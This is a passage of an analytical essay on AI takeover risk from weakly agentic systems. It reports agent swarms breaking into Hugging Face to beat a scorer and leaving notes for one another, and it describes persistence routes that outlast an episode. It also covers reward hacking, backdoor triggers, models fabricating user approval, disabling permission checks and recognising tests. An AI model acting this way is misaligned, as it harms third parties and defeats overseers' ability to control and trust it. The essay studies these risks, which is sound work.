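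Alexander wrote before METR's report and assumed that one AI system was trying to steal an answer key. The report supports his general account, since nearly all the agents it classified wanted to get past the scorer. His account fits less well with the agents that volunteered to sacrifice their own tasks for others, because an agent that wanted only to complete its own task would not do this. Many of these volunteers thought their tasks were already lost, though, and if training had rewarded teamwork, helping others could be one of the habits Alexander describes. But an agent with that habit is no longer pursuing only its assigned task, and one agent wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

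In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward said that the system had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, partly disagreed. He saw no sign that the model had developed malicious goals of its own, but said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

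METR's later findings support Hobbhahn. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and some agents wrote that they had permission to attack only the test server. Woodward is right that the behaviour began with an assigned task, and nobody has found a goal that came from anywhere else. The incident is therefore less like the story of an AI that secretly wants to rule the world, but it is not much less dangerous, because a group of agents with an assigned goal still broke into another company.

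Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). But most of those predictions were about strongly goal-directed AI. If they have come true, that is mainly evidence for the agency premise, and weaker evidence about what would happen if the premise were false.

### How much this says about weaker agents

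About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing without its usual cybersecurity filters. These agents searched hard for new ways to reach an objective and kept going for days. They had no goal that carried over between runs, but within a run they were far from weakly agentic. A less persistent model might have given up on an impossible task instead of looking for help.

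OpenAI's follow-up tests support this. When it gave its models the standing instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it can fix the problem, but its claims suggest that fairly ordinary changes to individual agents can stop a group from forming.

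The agents' similarity may also have helped them coordinate. METR noticed they often understood one another's messages with surprisingly little context, perhaps because most were copies of the same model working on related tasks. A population of different models from competing companies might coordinate less well. The underlying behaviour is not unique to OpenAI, however. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, and METR mentions improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

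The evidence also has gaps. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI says that training rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, but outsiders have not had the same chance to check this explanation. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing, so it may have made them seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were.

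The games and the petrol stations are a better guide to weakly agentic systems than the Hugging Face incident. Groups of such systems can crash a market, keep prices high or use up a shared resource, and if they ran essential services the damage could be catastrophic. It is harder to see how they would resist attempts to undo the harm. When the exchange paused trading in 2010, the selling programs did not try to trade on another exchange. The agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways around obstacles, but each of them could do that before it joined the group.

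## Short episodes of strong optimization

The agents that attacked Hugging Face searched hard for ways around obstacles while they ran, and none of them needed a goal that would outlast the run. Many AI systems already work like this. A coding agent can spend hours trying one repair after another, but once it hands over the result, its working state disappears and it stops trying to fix the bug. Such a system acts as an agent only intermittently over a year, but during a task it may search as hard as any planner in the standard argument.

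The quality of the plan a system chooses depends on how many options it compares and how accurately it scores them, and it makes no difference whether the system pursues any goal or remembers anything afterwards. If the quality of possible plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten random plans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. People have the least experience with plans that far from the ordinary, so they are less likely to have ruled out side effects.

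A system also does not need a persistent goal to seek useful means. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a fairly small language model move through simple mazes one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal on every run. The researchers could also decode plans several moves long from its internal activity. But when they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key on 17 percent of runs, so planning does not explain all of its key collecting.

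### Optimality is the tiger

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) describes a hypothetical language model that hardly anyone would call an agent. It has no wants, no memory and almost no knowledge of its own situation, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model responds with a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code the model returns.

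Training had made the model good at answering questions, and a program that automatically tries many ideas may get more paperclips than a shopping tip would. The model could therefore give such a program as its answer without wanting to become an agent. In Veedrac's metaphor, the tiger is the quality of the answers, and agents are only its teeth, the most effective tool available to the model.

Veedrac then describes what might happen if the user ran the program. One query identifies poor coordination between the separate attempts and generates code that shows later queries how much time is left. Others spread to more computers and start a shared database. The best-organised branch shuts down the rest. The model is no more intelligent than before, but the system built around it can now plan, store information and expand.

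Simple prohibitions do not help much in the story. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests using a different model. If the model is allowed only to give advice about a paperclip factory, it helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions.

The essay is more persuasive about how an agent could appear than about how it could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Veedrac allows that the program might crash, and each new layer of generated code adds another chance of a crash. Veedrac also concedes that the structure would probably be an agent by the time it became that dangerous, and that the user can decline to run the code. Declining would be much harder if the model were trying to get the code run.

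One commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* objects that claims like "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" are clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. That seems right about agency in general, because a large part of agency is finding good plans in unfamiliar situations. But the essay's argument requires only that a system can search very hard while having a goal that lasts for one answer, as chess engines do.

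### Completion or continuation

The paperclip program suggests that a system with no persistent goal can cause a catastrophe in a single episode only if the harm is complete before the episode ends, or if the episode leaves behind something that continues the harm. Harm counts as complete once it no longer depends on anyone's further decisions, even if most of the damage comes later. Releasing a sufficiently contagious and lethal pathogen would qualify.

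Several kinds of thing could carry the harm forward.

| What the episode leaves | How the harm continues | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | It acts on a schedule or restarts itself | Find and delete every copy |
| A stored instruction | A later episode reads it and resumes the work | Inspect or erase the notes |
| A changed successor | Altered training data affects how the next model behaves | Restore an earlier version or retrain |
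| A persuaded person | That person keeps pursuing the plan | Change the person's mind or restrain them |

A short episode of strong optimization may leave behind something harmful that keeps running, but that alone is not enough for a catastrophe. If it leaves a script that sends the same harmful email every hour, an administrator can block the script in minutes. To cause a catastrophe, whatever remains has to do its damage before anyone reacts, or keep working despite people's attempts to remove it.

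A chess engine does not meet the condition at all, because it acts only on the board and leaves behind only a record of the moves. Making it search harder would change nothing outside chess.

A trading program can do serious harm in a single run. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The contracts and debts such a program creates still bind people after it stops, but the program is no longer searching for new trades that could add to the losses, and governments can close markets, cancel trades and rescue banks. A worldwide crash might be a catastrophe, though it is hard to see how it could be an existential one.

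A long-running research agent is a more difficult case because it writes code and has access to other computers. Suppose a company asks one to make sure an experiment finishes over a holiday weekend. A good solution is a small program that restarts the experiment whenever it stops and moves it to another machine if the first one fails. The agent's episode ends on Friday evening. On Saturday, an engineer shuts down the experiment because it is damaging other work, and the program restarts it on another machine. The agent was not trying to defeat the engineer and is no longer running. The engineer can find and delete the program, but that would be harder if the program could query a capable model for ways around each new obstacle.

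### How much an episode can accomplish

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of how much AI systems can do in one episode. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its results. The curve has roughly this form:

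*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 percent. If *b* were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete three quarters of nine-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

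These hours measure how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task might take an agent an afternoon. An agent can also run for days and achieve nothing. 1,000 separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could do them in parallel. An example of a long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

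The trend is better established than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software, partly because models process images poorly.

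A more serious doubt is whether performance on tidy test problems carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from general capability scores, which may account for part of the gap. But other evidence also suggests a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*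 (Newsroom America, 2026).

Models are therefore much better at long tasks when a computer can check the result. This is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer is one of those tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. These flaws could give a user more control over a machine than they should have.

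### Whether a takeover could outlast its episode

Taking over a civilization would take far longer than any of these tasks. It would require gaining control of armies, factories and power stations, then keeping control while people tried to take it back. If each episode starts without a goal, nothing would connect the progress made in one episode to progress in the next. On this view, a system can search very intensively within an episode and still pose no risk of permanent disempowerment.

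If a takeover needed the work of 100 skilled people for five years (an invented figure), that would be about a million hours, or 37,000 times the longest horizon METR has measured. At the present rate of doubling, models would close that gap in about four and a half years. But Fithian's reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), gives a reason to distrust such extrapolations. Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if models thought faster, some delays would remain, such as the time needed to build factories and persuade people.

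One reply is that extinction does not require a takeover, since a system with access to a pathogen could release it in a single episode.

A project can also outlast the episodes that contribute to it, as projects did in the Hugging Face incident when agents left notes for one another. Companies have good commercial reasons to make such handovers reliable, because customers want AI to finish work that takes months. A developer might therefore build the persistence that short episodes lack for ordinary purposes, and a harmful project could use it too.

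According to this second reply, a takeover needs a persistent goal, but the goal need not be inside the model. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what passes from one episode to the next, for example by erasing notes, deleting scheduled programs and requiring a person to approve any new task. Each of these measures makes the system less useful for long projects, so competition will discourage developers from using them.

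### Gaming the grader

The clearest evidence of strong optimization within an episode comes from *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking happens often enough that METR checks for it before publishing any time horizon. METR runs an agent six times on each task, uses keyword searches and AI models to flag suspicious runs, and has several people review those runs before settling the score. In the Hugging Face incident, a much more extreme case, the agents spent days trying to defeat a nonexistent check on their answers.

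An agent can game its score without having any goal that outlasts the task. But if the episode is part of training, a trick that worked once can become a tendency in the next version of the model without anyone planning it.

The usual remedy is to notice the trick and change the reward so that the trick no longer increases it. This fails when people cannot recognise the trick, which is more likely if it takes several steps that each look harmless on their own.

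### Training that looks only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step tricks even when nobody can detect them. The name stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reinforce a step according to different totals:

*ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps*

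*MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step*

The overseer approves a step if it seems likely to be useful later, judging this without seeing how things turn out. An agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. It gains nothing in training from setting up a later reward in a way the overseer does not understand.

#### Three experiments

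The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested the method in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

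In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model with ordinary training never mentioned nationality, but it learned to convey it through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

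The model hid information about nationality when a monitor penalised any mention of it, and still did so when the researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. The penalty may therefore not have taught the model to hide the information. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality before the experiment began.

The last setting was a grid with two boxes, in which an agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points for every step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box went in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both, which raised its total if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimized over more steps were more likely to learn to do this, and a fully myopic agent did not learn it.

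These controlled demonstrations used a model from 2024 and a toy world, so they show that the mechanism works but not how well it would restrain a current agent. They also show that developers could easily undo it. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, hidden signals of nationality reappeared.

#### The cost and the size of a step

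MONA almost inevitably gives up some performance, because it does not train for the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA therefore excludes good strategies that people do not understand along with bad ones.

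In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use the method yet, since people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That advice looks less safe now that agents have kept breaking into real systems for days before anyone shut them down, though better monitoring would also have helped.

MONA has no effect on tricks that need only one step, such as code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. It also removes only the incentive from this stage of training, so a model might still plan ahead because of something it learned earlier. Developers have to choose steps small enough that none could be unacceptably dangerous on its own, which might mean very small steps for a very capable system. Veedrac's paperclip program would be a single step, because the model produces all of it in one answer. MONA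 would discourage it only if the overseer read the program and saw why nobody should run it.

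## Rare triggers across billions of uses

A training method such as MONA may make harmful optimization rare without eliminating it, and the remaining risk depends on how often people use the system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. A model that behaves well in all but one of every billion uses is weakly agentic on average, but at a billion uses a day it could still be strongly goal-directed about once a day.

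### The chance of at least one failure

If each use independently has a probability *p* of triggering some behaviour, the chance that it occurs at least once in *N* uses is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᵖᴺ*

Suppose *p* is one in a billion and people use the model a billion times a day. Then *pN* is 1, and the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63 percent on a given day and 99.9 percent over a week. An evaluator who ran 10,000 tests before release would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the behaviour.

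Most triggered instances could do little harm. A chatbot that turned ruthless while helping with a recipe, for example, would have no means of doing serious damage. A catastrophe requires that the instance has the means to cause one and that nobody stops it, conditions that alarming versions of the argument tend to leave out. If *q* is the chance that a triggered instance meets both, the expected number of catastrophes a day is *pqN*. With *q* at one in a million, the same numbers give an average of one catastrophe in a million days, or about one in 2,700 years.

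That is still a chance of about 3.6 percent per century, which few people would accept if the catastrophe were extinction. The chance is proportional to three quantities, and nobody knows two of them. Ten times as many uses would shorten the expected wait to 270 years.

Multiplying *p* by *q* also assumes that failures are no more common in dangerous uses than in others. Suppose that one use in a million gives the model access to something that could cause a catastrophe, and that failures are 1,000 times as common in those uses, perhaps because the tasks are longer and harder. The overall failure rate would rise by only 0.1 percent, too little to notice. But if every failure in those uses were catastrophic, the expected wait would fall from 2,700 years to less than three. The risk therefore depends far more on the failure rate in a few high-stakes settings than on the rate over all uses.

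### Shared triggers

The formula treats every use as independent, but copies of a model are identical, so an input that sets off one copy will tend to set off others. The trigger might be a date, a news event or a faulty update to a popular program. Anthropic describes an attack in which someone sends an email containing a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every agent that summarises the email.

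In each row of this table, an average of one use a day goes wrong.

| Trigger | How often it occurs | Uses affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each use | Most days | Usually one or two |
| Shared by 1,000 uses | About once in 2.7 years | 1,000 |
| Shared by a million uses | About once in 2,700 years | 1 million |

If an affected instance's chance *q* of causing a catastrophe did not depend on how many others were affected, sharing a trigger would not change the expected number of catastrophes. But *q* would probably rise with the number affected, because a security team that can contain one bad instance may be unable to contain a million, and instances that turn bad at the same time might also coordinate.

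Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one case in 1,000, and a monitor misses one harmful action in 1,000. If their errors are independent, harm gets through once in a million cases. If the monitor is a copy of the same model and fails on the same inputs, harm gets through once in 1,000 cases.

Some shared triggers also persist. If a model behaved differently after a certain date, every instance that started later would also be affected. The behaviour could continue for months, even though no instance had a goal that outlasted its own run. Shared triggers are therefore more relevant to permanent disempowerment than scattered, unconnected failures.

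### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers cannot find very rare failures just by running more tests. After *n* tests without a failure, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests.

Jones and colleagues try to extrapolate from small samples. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model that complies with a request once in 1,000 attempts would almost always pass a single test, but its elicitation probability of 0.1 percent is still useful for the extrapolation.

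The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

*score = −log(−log(elicitation probability))*

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They extend the line to forecast the probability for the worst query in a larger sample. If the scores follow this line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast would then be about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

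To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to get Claude models to explain how to make the substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

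In another experiment, closer to the subject of takeover, the researchers gave a model many different standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere. They used a small sample of the instructions to forecast the highest probability of a bad answer that any instruction would produce. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

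These are good results for a hard problem, but the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion daily uses is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, and it needs a gradual trend to extrapolate. If a model misbehaved only when a query contained a particular password, its behaviour on every other query could look perfect, and the forecast would miss the danger.

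Later methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a model, count its harmful outputs, and correct for how much more likely they are than in the original. If the unsafe version produces a harmful output in one in ten attempts, and that output is 1,000 times as likely as in the original, the original would produce it once in 10,000 attempts. The method can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original would usually contain no harmful output.

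Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare behaviour occurs by working in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six stages are enough to reach behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. They tested the method on 12 models, using the fairly harmless faults of rambling and repetition. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the results as rates for ordinary use.

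### Contexts that switch behaviour

There is experimental evidence that a trigger can change a model's behavior so sharply that extrapolating from tests without the trigger fails. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and its wider misalignment also appeared only with that phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have approved the model.

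Betley's group added that trigger on purpose, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training creates one. In a follow-up, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from a model's internal activity before the narrow training, which might help testers decide where to look.

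Developers have also produced a milder version by accident. Anthropic found that some training tasks for Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, rewarded guessing login details. The model carried the habit over to other computer-use tasks. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Computer use is common enough for testing to reveal such a habit, but a habit confined to a rarer context could go unnoticed for much longer.

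### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

Companies now publish some of the rates used in the formula. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety checks or broken permission systems in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In one case, the model made up a quotation of a user approving a deletion. In fewer than 0.001 percent of completions, it created scripts to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off.

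At a billion uses a day, even a rate of 0.001 percent would mean 10,000 incidents a day. But the published figures are upper limits, and these actions were attempts to finish a user's task. Another safeguard blocked some of them, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. So the figures don't give a value of *p* for the behaviour a takeover would require, which is presumably much rarer.

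The rate can be far higher in another setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. That rate is more than 2,000 times the 0.01 percent limit, though the comparison is between different models in even more different settings.

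Attackers can raise the rate as well. On a benchmark of hidden instructions written by human testers, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. When a program trained on 40 coding scenarios attacked the same product in those scenarios, 57 percent of attempts succeeded, or 13 percent with extra defences. All the successes in the 57 percent figure came when an older model answered in Fable's place, as happens when a filter flags a request. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion uses may therefore be much more common when someone is searching for it.

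Difficult tests and missing safeguards make models look worse than they are in ordinary use, but models that recognise a test may look better than they are. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

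They therefore built a more realistic test by taking real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It did so in 35 of every 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, it would have about a 10 percent chance of catching one.

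OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but halving *p* in the opening example would lower the daily chance of a failure only from 63 to 39 percent.

Models' recognition of tests is also becoming a bigger problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The newsletter Transformer reported that Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra of limited use because of evaluation awareness.

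Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still estimates low expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. One limitation it lists is that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

### Near misses

If *q* is one in a million, there will be about a million harmless failures for every catastrophe, so people should get plenty of warning. Let *d* be the chance that people notice a given failure and fix its cause. The chance that a catastrophe comes before the fix is then about

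*q / (q + d)*

If *d* is only 1 percent, this is about one in 10,000. Even poor monitoring helps a great deal if the harmless failures have the same cause as the catastrophic one.

Events in 2026 partly support this reply. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Nine days later, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. In a new test that OpenAI based on its own incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

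But people had overlooked earlier warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, since the search deliberately included many transcripts from unrelated work. In a separate case, an external tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. The tester discovered only afterwards that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same.

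Near misses are also less useful against a shared trigger, because its first occurrence may affect every copy at once. And they give no warning of a failure that occurs only when a model has the means to do serious harm. Even a model that isn't waiting for its chance could fail this way, because a habit learned in training might appear only in long tasks with broad permissions rather than in short tasks without them. Harmless failures elsewhere would then provide no evidence of the habit, and *d* would be close to zero until the first serious failure.

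## Weakly agentic systems that build strongly agentic successors

Like a failure rate, evidence that AI is only weakly agentic applies only to the models tested, and companies replace their best models every few months. Premise 3 of the argument for negligible risk is that advanced AI will be weakly agentic, or that people can keep it that way. That could be true of every system in use this year, and a company could still release a strongly agentic one next year.

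Weak agency may therefore be a stage before someone builds strongly goal-directed systems. The argument holds only if nobody ever does, which is much harder to ensure than a temporary period of weak agency. If each new generation of models had a 10 percent chance of being the first strongly goal-directed one, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be about 35 percent.

Weakly agentic AI might also shorten the stage:

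1. AI research consists largely of steps that need skill but no persistent goal.
2. Weakly agentic AI can do many of these steps.
3. Developers want strongly goal-directed systems, because customers will pay for work that nobody has to direct.
4. Developers will therefore use weakly agentic AI to build strongly goal-directed AI sooner than they otherwise could.

### Research as a series of bounded tasks

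Training a new model involves collecting text, removing duplicates, writing code, finding out why a run crashed and comparing the results with those of the last attempt. An AI system can fix the crash without having the new model's success as a goal, because the company supplies that persistent goal.

Epoch AI has tried to list all the work involved. Its first version groups more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Engineering is easier to split into separate jobs, but research may be divisible too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. It reports an internal experiment in which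 Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a good next step from a record of the work so far takes judgement, but it can be done in one short episode. The experiment does not show that a long series of such choices would produce a sensible project.

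AI can also help develop its successors without producing brilliant ideas. Genewein and colleagues attribute most improvements in training efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. They note that AI can speed up its own development while falling well short of automating research, for example by producing better training data for the next model.

### How much AI research AI now does

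In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work by similar systems, but a constant bias would not explain such a large increase.

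METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes the estimate hard to check.

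If both central estimates are roughly right, Claude must also save a lot of time on work it does not lead. By Amdahl's law, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old speed. METR's figures imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison is only suggestive, because the share of work and the pace of improvement are different quantities.

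#### Inventing a training method

At Anthropic, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can do a whole project, from the idea to the finished result. Each of the two models got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to invent a method of further training that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

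On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and when the researchers adjusted for that and excluded improvements outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still did not fully match its results, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, along with coming up with one.

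#### Answering an open-ended question

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reported a test in which success was harder to define. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers were asked to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions, and the same researchers reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

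The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. But the reviewers' preferences do not easily explain why the agents left so much of the budget unspent.

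### Whether research needs strong agency

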